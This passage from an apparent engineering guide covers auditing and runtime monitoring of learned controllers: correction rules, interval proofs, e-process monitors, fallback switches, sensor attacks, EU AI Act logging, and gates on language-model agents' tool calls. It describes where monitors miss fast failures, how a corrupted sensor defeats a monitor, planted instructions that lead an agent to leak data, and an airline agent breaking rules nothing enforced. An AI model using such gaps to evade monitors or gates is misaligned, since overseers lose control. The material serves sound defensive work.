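REGUARD also uses the reference controllers to correct the policy. In each bad scenario, it compares the policy's action with the reference controller's and labels the state "back off", "push harder" or "abstain". A second program learns short rules that predict these labels from the policy's inputs, with thresholds taken from normal operation. One of Park's rules allows a fast server again when it has little work, a particular slow server has a backlog and the whole system is lightly loaded. For the meter-following policy, a rule might subtract 0.1 from the proposed change whenever the room is warmer than it is on 95% of normal steps.

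The rules leave the policy's action unchanged when none of them applies. This is the main advantage of rules over retraining, which changes the network's output everywhere. In normal conditions, retraining on hard scenarios widened Park's gap by up to 81%, while the rules reduced the three controllers' gaps by 19–36%.

The first set of rules removed 79–85% of the gaps. Hè and colleagues then searched again with the rules in place, added the new failures to the data and learned a new set. After three rounds, the gaps the search could find averaged only 3.8% for Sage and 2.4% for Park. The rules also helped in scenarios that other search methods had generated, which makes it less likely that they only work on the failures REGUARD's own search finds.

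The rules are a second layer between the policy and the plant, so they change the system being tested. They must act before the enforcement layer. If a rule raised the action by 0.1 after enforcement, a permitted change of +0.3 at 26.5 °C would become +0.4, and the room could reach 27.1 °C.

Rules can also make a good policy worse. Liu trained networks to balance a pole under rules extracted from their own earlier behaviour, then tested them with the rules on and off. On average the rules helped, but one network scored 486 out of 500 without the rules and 96 with them. The operators should therefore repeat the tests for normal conditions after every new set of rules.

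### Proving something about the network itself

Sampling and searching test one input at a time, whereas interval propagation takes a whole range of inputs and computes a range guaranteed to contain the network's output for every one of them.

Take a very small cooling policy with two hidden units. Let d = x − 25 be the number of degrees above 25 °C, and let

h₁ = max(0, d)

h₂ = max(0, d − 1)

u = −0.5 · h₁ + 0.6 · h₂

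The engineers want to prove that this policy cools the room at every temperature from 26 to 27 °C, which means that u is always negative there. In this range d lies between 1 and 2, so h₁ lies between 1 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. The lowest possible output combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, and the highest output does the reverse:

lowest u = −0.5 · 2 + 0.6 · 0 = −1

highest u = −0.5 · 1 + 0.6 · 1 = +0.1

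The range includes positive values, so the proof fails, even though the policy does cool throughout, with outputs between −0.5 and −0.4. The calculated range is too wide because it combines h₁ = 1, which occurs at 26 °C, with h₂ = 1, which occurs at 27 °C.

Splitting the temperature range in half solves the problem. The same calculation puts u between −0.75 and −0.2 from 26 to 26.5 °C, and between −0.7 and −0.15 from 26.5 to 27 °C. Both ranges are negative, so the policy cools at every temperature between 26 and 27 °C, including those nobody has tested.

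For larger networks, a program stores each range as a centre c and a half-width e. A layer with weights W turns these into W·c and |W|·e, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Any constant terms shift only the centre. In the example, h₁ has centre 1.5 and h₂ has centre 0.5, both with half-width 0.5. The output has centre −0.75 + 0.3 = −0.45 and half-width 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55, which again gives the range from −1 to +0.1. The excess width tends to grow from layer to layer, so deep networks need many small pieces, and the number of pieces multiplies with each additional input that varies.

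#### Certificates for congestion control

*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), later renamed *Canopy*, uses this method during training. It trains a controller that sets the congestion window, the limit on how much data a sender may have in transit at once. The controller takes the window that a standard program suggests and multiplies it by a factor between ¼ and 4.

Yang and colleagues wanted the controller to have two properties. First, the window must not grow when recent delays have all been long, or shrink when they have all been short. Second, an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

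A pass-or-fail result provides little information for training, because an untrained network nearly always fails. Canopy therefore calculates the share of the output range that meets the requirement. In the cooling example, the output range runs from −1 to +0.1, and the policy cools in 1/1.1, or 91%, of it. In the best-performing setting, this share made up a quarter of the reward and the original performance measure made up the other three quarters. A reward definition for such a policy would have to list the share as a term.

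For the evaluation, Yang and colleagues divided the range of delays into 50 pieces at every step and tried to certify each piece. The table shows the percentage of steps at which all 50 passed.

| Requirement | Certified steps with Canopy's training |
|---|---|
| Do not grow the window after long delays | 50–66% |
| Do not shrink the window after short delays | 62–71% |
| Tolerate a 5% error in the measured delay | 44–70% |

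Orca, the earlier learned controller on which Canopy builds, passed less than 5% of the steps for the third requirement. For the other two requirements, Canopy passed about two to six times as many steps as Orca. Certified training also improved the measured results, with Canopy's 95th-percentile queueing delays 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones.

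Still, a third to a half of the steps had no complete certificate. The controller may break the requirement in some of those steps, and in others the ranges may be too wide to prove that it doesn't. Each certificate also covers only changes in delay, with other inputs, such as throughput and packet loss, fixed at the values observed in that step, so it does not cover a step with the same delays but a different loss rate.

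### From one output to the whole run

A proof about one output does not show where the system ends up after many steps. The small cooling policy provably cools the room whenever it is between 26 and 27 °C, but if it cooled by only 0.15 °C at 27 °C, a disturbance of +0.2 °C would still raise the room to 27.05 °C.

For the server room, engineers can close this gap with the temperature equation. They can split the range from 26 to 27 °C into quarter degrees and bound the next temperature in each piece. Between 26.75 and 27 °C, the policy's highest possible output is −0.275, so the next temperature is at most 27 − 0.275 + 0.2 = 26.925 °C. The other three pieces give lower values. Below 26 °C, the policy never warms the room, so the next temperature is at most 26.2 °C. A room that starts at or below 27 °C therefore stays there as long as the disturbance stays within its bound, even without an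 enforcement layer.

The same policy fails at low temperatures. Below 25 °C both hidden units are zero, so u = 0 and the policy does nothing. A run of cold disturbances takes the room from 18.1 to 17.9 °C in one step. The proof about high temperatures is correct, but the engineers would have to check low temperatures separately to find this failure.

Proofs about single steps can also miss a pattern that appears only over several steps. A policy could satisfy "cool above 25.2 °C and warm below 24.8 °C" and still make the room temperature swing above and below that range all day.

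Few controlled systems can be described by a one-line equation. Hè and colleagues did not try to prove anything about Sage's behaviour over time, because they would have needed a mathematical model of the network's layers, the operating system's timing, the queues and the changing link over hundreds of round trips. They consider this intractable in practice. For such systems, engineers can prove properties of single outputs but have to check the rest by sampling and searching.

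#### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Another approach is to copy the policy into a form that is easier to check. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action. For the server room, a tree could be as short as this:

| Temperature | Action | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Above 25.3 °C, up to 27 °C | −0.3 | 24.8 to 26.9 °C |
| 24.7 to 25.3 °C | 0 | 24.5 to 25.5 °C |
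| From 18 °C, below 24.7 °C | +0.3 | 18.1 to 25.2 °C |

The last column accounts for disturbances of up to 0.2 °C in either direction. All three ranges lie between 18 and 27 °C, so this short calculation proves that the tree keeps the room safe indefinitely.

VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, produces such trees by training them to imitate the actions a trained network would choose. Liu notes that VIPER also uses the network's estimates of future return to guide the imitation. These estimates show in which states a wrong action would reduce the return most, so VIPER can concentrate the tree's limited number of splits on those states. According to Liu, VIPER's developers formally verified the resulting policies on several control tasks.

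A proof about the tree does not apply to the network. If the two agree on 99% of steps, they differ on about three steps a day, and the proof does not cover what the network does on those steps. Hè and colleagues warn that such copies are least accurate in the unusual conditions where the worst failures occur. Engineers can avoid the problem by deploying the tree itself, if it performs well enough. Otherwise, the tree is useful mainly as a description that helps them decide what to test.

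Extracted rules can suggest tests even if they cover only part of the policy. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, extract rules from a policy and extend them to situations that should be equivalent. In the game Pac-Man, for example, a policy may have learned to avoid moving north into a wall. A person who knows the game extends this rule to the other directions, and the program enforces the extended rule while the policy plays. If the score rises, the policy had not learned the rule in those directions, and the tester can read the weakness from the rule.

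Tappler and colleagues found weaknesses this way in eleven simulated environments, six based on Pac-Man and five on motorway driving. The tester needs to know which situations are alike, but not which action is correct. For example, in a server room with two identical cooling units, a policy that runs the left unit when the left side heats up should run the right unit when the right side does. However, the extended rules are guesses, and a higher score supports them only under the reward used in the test.

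### Six properties that an audit can test separately

A policy that passes one of these tests may fail another, so a single grade for "auditability" is misleading. Liu's September 2026 study divides auditability into six properties and tests each separately. It covers eight networks for each of two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part arm.

| Property | What the test measures | Result |
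|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the log is unaltered and replays exactly | Passed on both tasks |
| Lossless coding | Whether a compressed log restores the original | Passed, but the files were 8–10% larger than with a standard compressor |
| Rule coverage | How often an extracted rule applies to a new decision, with all eight rule sets combined | 98.3% for the pole, 95.7% for the arm |
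| Behavioural agreement | How often two networks choose the same action in fresh states | 51.4% for one pair on the pole task |
| Composition quality | The score of a policy assembled from all eight rule sets | 206 out of 500 for the pole; four of the networks scored 500 on their own |
| Value-model reliability | Whether predictions of future return are good enough to choose actions by | Failed on both tasks |

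In testing, the important comparison is between the rules and the behaviour; trace integrity matters most in operation, when operators rely on the log to reconstruct what happened. Liu measured the overlap of two rule sets as the number of shared rules divided by the number of distinct rules across both sets. On the pole task, this averaged 0.56 over all 28 pairs of networks. The pair in the agreement test had an overlap of 0.58 and 77 conditions in common, and its rules prescribed the same action in all 77. Yet the two networks agreed in only 51.4% of fresh states, where always predicting each network's more common action would have been right 51.3% of the time.

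Two policies can produce the same coarse rule yet act differently most of the time. Liu divided each input into four bins and accepted a rule if the network took the same action on at least 70% of its visits to a combination of bins. Suppose one bin covers 25 to 26 °C and a room spends equal time at every temperature in it. Policy A cools above 25.3 °C and policy B cools below 25.7 °C. Each cools 70% of the time, so both receive the rule "between 25 and 26 °C, cool". But they take the same action only between 25.3 and 25.7 °C, which is 40% of the time.

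This small, single-author study measured agreement between only one pair of networks, one of the best (a score of 500) and the worst (131). Agreement between two good policies may therefore be far higher than the 51.4% it found. On the arm task, the rule sets overlapped by only 0.096 on average.

Even so, the gap between 0.58 and chance-level agreement shows that similar rules are not enough to treat two networks as the same policy. If the operators retrain the cooling policy and extract nearly the same rules, they still have to repeat the 3,000 days, the search and the proofs on the new network.

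## Monitoring the policy in operation

Once the cooling policy runs in the real room, the conditions its tests assumed can change even if nobody changes the network. To notice this, the operators need to record every step and regularly compare the record with the test results.

### What to record at each step

Suppose the room is at 26.5 °C, the policy proposes +0.5, and the enforcement layer reduces this to +0.3. There is no disturbance, so the next reading is 26.8 °C. With λ = 4, the operating log for this step would look like this.

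| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 26.5 °C, with the time and all other inputs | What input did the policy receive? |
| Proposed action | +0.5 | What would the policy do without the layer? |
| Executed action | +0.3 | What reached the plant? |
| Distance to the limit | 0.5 °C below 27 °C | How much margin was left? |
| Reason for intervention | Upper limit, u ≤ 26.8 − x | Which rule changed the action? |
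| Reward terms | Energy −4.6, warmth −7.2 | Which part of the reward moved? |
| Outcome outside the reward | 3 compressor starts in the past hour | Is something getting worse that the reward omits? |
| Versions | Policy 7, reward 3, limits 4 | Which network, formula and rules produced this row? |

At 100 bytes a row, a year of this log takes about 10 megabytes, so the operators can keep every row instead of a sample.

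The row is odd because, with λ = 4, the written reward falls as the room warms above 25 °C, so a well-trained policy would have cooled the room at 26.5 °C.

Two consecutive rows also test an assumption behind the safety proof. The disturbance is

w(t) = x(t+1) − x(t) − u(t)

where u(t) is the executed action. If the next reading had been 27.1 °C, the disturbance would have been 27.1 − 26.5 − 0.3 = +0.3, which exceeds the bound of 0.2. The proof would then no longer apply, even if the policy had done nothing wrong. An engineer who used the proposed action by mistake would get +0.1 and miss the problem.

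The enforcement layer's records cannot cover everything. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal analysis of when people can justifiably rely on an AI system, points out that a safeguard can block only events the system controls and can use only information the system observes. The layer can reduce an action from +0.5 to +0.3, but it cannot close an open door or react to a hot corner that has no thermometer. The outside measure should therefore come from a separate instrument, such as the counters on the compressors.

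### Patterns that signal trouble

If the intervention rate climbs from 2% to 5% over a month, the policy may be meeting conditions it handles badly. The rate would also climb if the operators had lowered the ceiling from 27 to 26 °C. To check, engineers can apply the old limits to the logged proposals. If the rate drops back to about 2%, the new limits explain most of the rise. If nobody changed the limits, the engineers can compare rates at equal temperatures, because a hot week brings more steps near the ceiling. A rate that falls to zero also needs a check, because a crashed layer that passes every proposal logs no interventions. Engineers can detect such a crash by looking for executed actions outside the permitted range.

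Actions that stay at the limit for hours may mean that the policy relies on the layer to stop it, as Policy A did when it proposed +0.5 at every temperature. They may also mean that the plant needs all its power, for example to warm a room that starts at 18 °C. To help distinguish these cases, the engineers can calculate what a thermostat set to 25 °C, with the rule u = 0.5 · (25 − x), would have proposed in the same state. At 26.2 °C, it would also propose full cooling. At 25.1 °C, it would propose only −0.05, so a policy that proposes −0.5 there needs an explanation.

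When the reward rises while the outside measure gets worse, the policy may be exploiting the formula. But a technician testing the compressors during a cool week would produce the same pattern, since the weather lowers electricity use and the tests add starts. Breaking the reward into its terms, as the audit dashboard does, shows which term rose but not whether the policy caused the extra starts. To find out, operators can alternate the learned policy with the thermostat day by day, as Luo and colleagues did in their cooling trial, and compare compressor starts under similar weather.

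The last pattern is a state unlike any in the tests. Each input may look normal even though the combination is new, such as a light server load on the hottest afternoon of the year. The harmless explanation is a fault in the data. If someone replaces the electricity meter with one that reports watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours, the reading jumps from 10 to 10,000. A second meter would reveal the error, but the policy may already have acted on the wrong number. If the state is real, the engineers should test the policy on it in the simulator and let the thermostat run the room until they have the result.

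### Working through an alarm

Suppose the tests found an intervention rate of 2%. A day has 288 steps, so the operators should expect

288 · 0.02 = 5.8 interventions

with a standard deviation, if the steps are independent, of

√(288 · 0.02 · 0.98) = 2.4

One day the log records 15 interventions, which is 3.9 standard deviations above the expected number. Under a normal distribution, a count that high would occur about once in 20,000 days. Counts of rare events have a longer upper tail, so the exact binomial calculation gives about once in 1,200 days, which is still rare enough to look alarming.

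However, the steps are seldom independent. A room near its ceiling at one step is usually still near it five minutes later, so interventions come in runs. Suppose each run lasts five steps and the runs start independently. The average is still 5.8 interventions a day, but they now come from about 1.15 runs. The standard deviation rises to 5.4, and a day with 15 or more interventions, which takes only three runs, occurs about once in nine days.

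The engineers can avoid assuming that interventions are independent by using the 3,000 days they simulated before deployment. If they set the alarm just above the 30th-highest daily count, about 1% of normal days will trigger it. This works only if interventions cluster in the simulator as they do in the real room.

Daily checking also produces false alarms. At a rate of 1% a day, the operators should expect 3.7 a year, and the chance of at least one is 97%. If they watch for all four patterns, each at the same rate, they should expect about 15. They could demand stronger evidence each day, but then a small, lasting change in the policy's behaviour might never trigger an alarm.

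### A monitor that allows constant checking

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an anytime-valid monitor, which keeps the probability of a false alarm below a chosen level no matter how often people check it.

Their monitor tests a barrier certificate, a function B(x) that scores how dangerous each state is. Unlike the barrier function h in the earlier sections, B grows towards danger. It has three properties:

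- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 outside the safe set.
- Inside the safe set, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value.

If all three properties hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most B's initial value. A room that starts with B = 0.10 would have at least a 90% chance of staying safe forever. The first two properties are easy to build into the function. But when a network has learned B from data, the third may fail in states that the data did not cover, or after the plant changes.

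#### The e-process

The monitor places bets against the third property. It starts with a score M(0) = 1 and updates it at every step:

M(t+1) = M(t) · (1 + β(t) · [B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t))])

where β(t) is the size of the bet. The score grows when B rises and shrinks when B falls. Suppose B goes from 0.10 to 0.12, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.15, with a constant bet of 5. The four factors are 1.10, 1.10, 0.95 and 1.10, and the score reaches 1.26.

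If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so every bet is fair or unfavourable. The expected score then never exceeds 1, whenever one stops. A non-negative score with this property is called an e-process. Ville's inequality limits how often such a score can grow large:

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long monitoring continues, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20.

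The monitor must set each bet before the next reading arrives. The bet can be at most 1/B(x), so that the score cannot become negative even if B falls to zero. Cao and colleagues choose the bet from recent changes in B, giving less weight to older ones. The monitor bets more when B has been rising steadily and nothing when the weighted sum of recent changes is negative.

#### What the guarantee assumes

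The guarantee holds without a model of the room or independent steps, because the third property concerns the expected change given everything that has happened so far. A similar bet on interventions would require the chance of an intervention to be at most 2% at every step, whatever came before. A hot afternoon would raise that chance above 2% even if the policy was working as well as it did in the tests.

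The method assumes that the monitor measures the state correctly and that the policy and the certificate stay fixed during an episode. It limits false alarms but not missed ones, so a silent monitor does not prove that the certificate is valid. An alarm also does not mean that the system is about to leave the safe set. In one simulation where the certificate was no longer valid, 47% of runs raised an alarm but none left the safe set.

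Each guarantee covers one episode. If the operators restart the monitor every morning with α = 0.05, they could see up to 18 false alarms a year on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 365 days below 5%, they could divide α by 365, but the score would have to reach 7,300 instead of 20 on a single day to raise an alarm. Alternatively, they could let one episode run without restarting the monitor.

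#### The test on a robot arm

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a pre-trained network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had three tasks, including opening a drawer. They introduced six faults, including rotated movement commands and a constant force on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its brakes.

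| Result in 180 runs with faults | No stop | Stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Left the workspace | 83 | 19 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 10 |

No fault-free run triggered an alarm. To get earlier alarms, the team used a threshold that starts low and rises during the run, but with their settings this increases the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, 40 runs left the workspace.

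The monitor missed some of the fastest failures, in which the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps. The cap on the bet helps explain why. If B rises steadily, the score grows by at most the same factor, so a steady rise from 0.10 to 1 multiplies the score by at most 10, which is not enough to reach a threshold of 20. Missing these failures is statistically reasonable, because one departure does not refute, at the 5% level, a certificate that allows a 10% chance of leaving the safe set. But the monitor is inadequate as protection, so the operators still need the enforcement layer and a switch that responds to the temperature itself.

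### Switching to a fallback controller

The enforcement layer corrects one action at a time, while a fallback switch transfers control of the plant from the policy to a trusted controller. For the server room, this controller could be the thermostat rule u = 0.5 · (24 − x), which asks for full cooling at 25 °C and above. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) explains that this design is appealing because engineers have to verify only the fallback and the switching condition, both of which are much simpler than the policy.

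The switch needs three sets of states. The safe set is the range up to 27 °C. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can bring the system back without the system leaving the safe set. The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor leaves the policy in control. It must be small enough that the system is still in the recoverable set when the fallback takes over.

Al-Eryani calls it a common error to treat the safe and recoverable sets as the same. In the server room, the two sets coincide at the warm end when actions take effect immediately, because full cooling lowers the temperature by at least 0.3 °C even under the worst disturbance. If a delayed action of +0.5 °C is still pending, a room at 26.9 °C is safe but not recoverable.

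Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the policy, because otherwise the fallback cannot undo what the policy did. He models a network in which overload can grow by itself. The thermostat can manage with the same 0.5 °C limit, because a warm room in this example does not keep warming unless something heats it.

#### How early to switch

If the state-dependent limit fails and only the fixed limit |u| ≤ 0.5 remains, the room can warm by 0.7 °C per step. If the monitor trips when a reading exceeds the trigger temperature, the room may already be 0.7 °C above it, and each step of switching delay can add another 0.7 °C.

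| Extra steps under the policy after the monitor trips | Highest safe trigger (°C) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3 |
| 1 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 24.9 |

With two extra steps, the trigger lies below 25 °C, the temperature the written reward favours, so the fallback would take over repeatedly during normal operation.

Time spent on estimating the state counts as delay too. If a monitor needs three readings to work out the state, its estimate describes the room as it was two steps earlier. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) gives the basic time budget:

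T(decision) + T(assurance) + T(enforcement) ≤ T(control)

The system must calculate the policy's action, check that it is safe and deliver it within one control period. That period is five minutes in the server room and between 10 milliseconds and 1 second in the mobile networks that Al-Eryani studies.

Returning control to the learned policy also requires a delay. If the policy resumes control as soon as the room cools to 26.2 °C, it may warm the room again and start a cycle. Engineers prevent this with a dwell time, a minimum period between switches that must be longer than an action takes to show its effect. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), an experiment with AI agents that control a mobile network, the whole loop took about seven seconds, so the dwell time was eight. The test software would not start a run with a dwell time shorter than the loop.

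The safety check may also fail to finish in time. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes blocking high-risk actions when this happens and opening a priority audit case. Lower-risk actions may go ahead, but the system must log and escalate them. Repeated timeouts put the whole system into a restricted mode. In the server room, switching to the thermostat after a timeout would be safer than blocking the action, because a room without active cooling can warm by 0.2 °C every step.

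### When the monitor's measurements are corrupted

All these triggers depend on sensor readings. The margin for a thermometer that reads up to 0.4 °C low works because the thermometer's error has a known bound, but an attacker who controls a sensor can make it report any value.

Suppose the room has two thermometers and an attacker may control one of them. The first reads 25 °C and the second 27.5 °C. The room may be safe and the second reading false, or it may be too hot and the first reading false. Both cases produce the same data, so no monitor can distinguish them, however good its model or fast its computer. Any monitor must therefore sometimes interrupt the policy when the room is safe or leave it in control when the room is unsafe. With a third thermometer measuring the same temperature, the two correct readings would agree and the monitor could reject the false one.

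Al-Eryani proves a general version of this result. If an attacker can corrupt q measurements, a monitor can keep the system safe without needless interruptions only if removing any 2q measurements still leaves enough to determine the safety-relevant part of the state. Protecting against one corrupted thermometer therefore requires three thermometers. The proof uses a linear model and assumes that the attacker can steer the system into the states that the sensors cannot distinguish. With random measurement noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees safety.

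A cautious monitor can switch to the fallback whenever any state consistent with the readings is unsafe. This protects the room, but an attacker can force the switch by faking a high reading. Authenticating the sensors does not solve the problem, because a valid signature identifies the thermometer that sent a reading but does not verify the reading. Instruments that the attacker cannot reach are more useful. If these alone determine the safety-relevant state, the monitor can switch at the right time even when every other sensor gives false readings.

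### Who reviews an alarm, and what reopens the audit

An alarm needs a named person with the authority to act on it. The operator on duty can switch to the thermostat at once, since an unnecessary switch wastes only some electricity. An engineer can then replay the logged rows to look for the cause. Someone who did not train the policy should be involved in deciding whether to put it back in control. At two hours per review, 18 false alarms a year would take 36 hours, so the operators should choose the false-alarm rate with their staffing in mind.

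They should log the review as well. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. For the server room, the record should include who received the alarm and when, what that person decided, and why.

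Some changes make parts of the earlier audit out of date.

| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| New network weights | All tests, searches and proofs, and the baseline intervention rate |
| New λ or reward term | The reward checks, then everything above once the network has been retrained |
| Ceiling lowered to 26 °C | The limit calculation, the tests of the layer and the baseline intervention rate |
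| Disturbances of up to 0.4 °C | The limit calculation, the fallback trigger and the simulations |
| New or relocated thermometer | The sensor margin and the comparison with a second instrument |
| New correction rules, such as REGUARD's | The tests in normal conditions |

A change in the disturbance is the easiest to overlook, because it can happen without any decision by the operators. Calculating w(t) from the log at every step reveals it.

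The EU's AI Act has a narrower legal test for a "substantial modification". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the law, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. A monthly retraining that the provider planned from the start may therefore not count, even though it requires new tests.

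### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum fields only for certain biometric systems, so the provider of a controller must decide which events are relevant. The AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging each inference with its metadata, detecting drift and giving every dataset a unique identifier.

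The duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. Article 12 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

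The cooling controller's classification as high-risk would depend partly on whether it is a safety component. The amended Act excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation, which seems to fit a controller that saves electricity. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, as might happen if the servers supported a hospital. The answer is less clear if the only risk is damage to the servers, because the general definition of a safety component mentions danger to property, but the rule that overrides the exclusion mentions only health and safety.

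If the controller is a safety component of machinery, Article 12 will not apply to it directly. The amendment moves machinery to a separate regime and requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

High-risk systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An operator who significantly redesigns a controller installed before that date could therefore become subject to the logging duty. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the new dates.

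## Limits on the tool calls of language-model agents

The cooling policy outputs one number every five minutes, and a single inequality can limit all its actions. A language-model agent is also a learned policy, but it outputs text. The text may include a tool call, which names a program, such as an email client or a payment service, and gives its arguments. An enforcement layer can check the call before the program runs. For agents, engineers usually call this layer a gate.

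Suppose the operators of the server room let such an agent order spare parts and pay the suppliers. They write a rulebook for the agent that includes a spending limit of $100 a day. Researchers who study agents call such a rulebook a policy, but it is a text for the agent to follow, not a trained function.

### How a tool call differs from a temperature change

An email can contain any text, so no range or list of permitted values covers every email the agent might send. Projection also has no obvious equivalent for emails. The nearest safe alternative to a change of +0.5 °C may be +0.3 °C, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between an email that reveals a password and a safe one. Most gates therefore either allow a call or block it.

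The effect of a call also depends on where its content came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give the example of an agent that sends an email. The email is harmless if it draws only on a public document, but it may leak data if the agent has also read a confidential file and an outsider's document containing planted instructions. Their system, FORGE, records which messages and files may have influenced each call, and can block an external email that depends on both untrusted and confidential material.

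Many tools carry out any request they receive. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an agent working for a simulated airline. The agent had the airline's rules in its prompt, but nothing enforced them, and the booking system accepted any well-formed request, including cancellations the rules forbade. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up in the wrong state without any error message.

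### Checking a payment before it runs

The gate for the payment tool keeps its own record of what the agent has spent today. When the agent proposes a payment of v dollars, the gate allows it if

spent + v ≤ 100

and then adds v to the total. Otherwise it blocks the payment and returns an error that names the rule, so that the agent can try something else.

A $100 cap on each call would allow ten $90 payments in a day, totaling $900. Applying the cap to the running total instead stops the second payment, which would bring the total to $180. The fixed limit on the room's temperature had the same weakness as the per-call cap, since small permitted steps could add up.

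The operators also have to decide what the total covers. The table shows four payments proposed on the same day, in order.

| Proposed payment | Cap of $100 per call | $100 per supplier per day | $100 per day in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 to supplier A | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| $90 to supplier A | Allow | Block | Block |
| $10 to supplier A | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| $90 to supplier B | Allow | Allow | Block |
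| Total paid | $280 | $190 | $100 |

A total per supplier would still let the agent pay $90 to each of ten suppliers. Whichever total the operators choose, the gate has to check and update it in a single operation. Otherwise the gate could check two payments proposed at the same moment against a total of zero and approve both.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this result to agents. A safety property is a rule for which every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterward. The daily cap is a safety property because the agent breaks it with the payment that takes the total above $100.

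The rule "every payment must eventually receive a confirmation" is not a safety property, because the confirmation may still arrive however long the operators have waited, so the rule is never violated at a definite moment. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation came could enforce this rule, but a gate has to decide at once and cannot recall a payment it has allowed. Operators can often choose an enforceable rule instead, such as "no payment without an earlier approval".

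Ray considers gates that let no violation through and never interfere with a sequence of calls that obeys the rule. Such a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which histories are still permitted. This result assumes that the facts the gate looks up are correct and that the rule is possible to obey.

The gate enforces a safety property by tracking the history of calls and blocking any call that would break the rule. It cannot enforce other rules. If a rule is not a safety property, some endless sequence of calls breaks it even though, at every step, the calls so far could still have continued in a way that obeyed it. The gate may not interfere with sequences that obey the rule, so it has to allow each of these calls, and the agent breaks the rule.

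Rules differ in how much memory they need.

| Rule | What the gate must remember |
|---|---|
| No payment above $100 | Nothing |
| No messages after the user withdraws access | Whether the user has withdrawn it |
| Only the person who logged in may open the account | Who logged in |
| At most $100 per supplier per day | One total for each supplier and day |

For the last rule, Ray keeps a separate counter for each supplier on each day, so no counter ever has to go down. The date must come from a clock that the operators trust.

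Counters that only go up also make a rulebook easier to check in advance. An auditor may want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never does probably contains a mistake. If the rules only compare these counters with fixed numbers, a program can always find the answer. It has finitely many cases to check because every total above 100 has the same consequences as 101, and it needs to consider only one supplier because the suppliers' totals do not interact.

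No program can answer the question in every case if the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up, as a total might after a refund, and can test whether each is zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer, so answering the question would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no program can do in general. A gate can still enforce these rules on each call.

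*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a related limit for guards that inspect text. If a model can produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. No algorithm can decide from the text of an arbitrary script whether running it would ever delete a file. A guard that blocks every script that would delete a file must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones. The theorem does not establish how often such errors occur in practice.

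Amer and colleagues point out that exact enforcement may still be possible while the script runs. A monitor that can see and stop every action only has to recognise the deletion when the script attempts it. This is a reason to check an agent's actions rather than judge the text that requests them.

### When a judge has to read the content

Some rules depend on meaning, such as "send no personal data to unapproved recipients". To enforce them, the gate needs a judge, usually another language model, that gives each call a risk score. The gate blocks calls that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (forbidden calls that pass) but increases false blocks (permitted calls that are stopped). The information available to the judge limits how low the miss rate can be for any given rate of false blocks.

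Ray sets the threshold from examples of known violations. With n examples and a target miss rate τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score among them, where

k = (n + 1) · τ, rounded down

If k is zero, the gate has to block everything. With 17 examples and a target of 5%, k is 0.9, which rounds down to zero. At that target, at least 19 examples are needed to keep k above zero.

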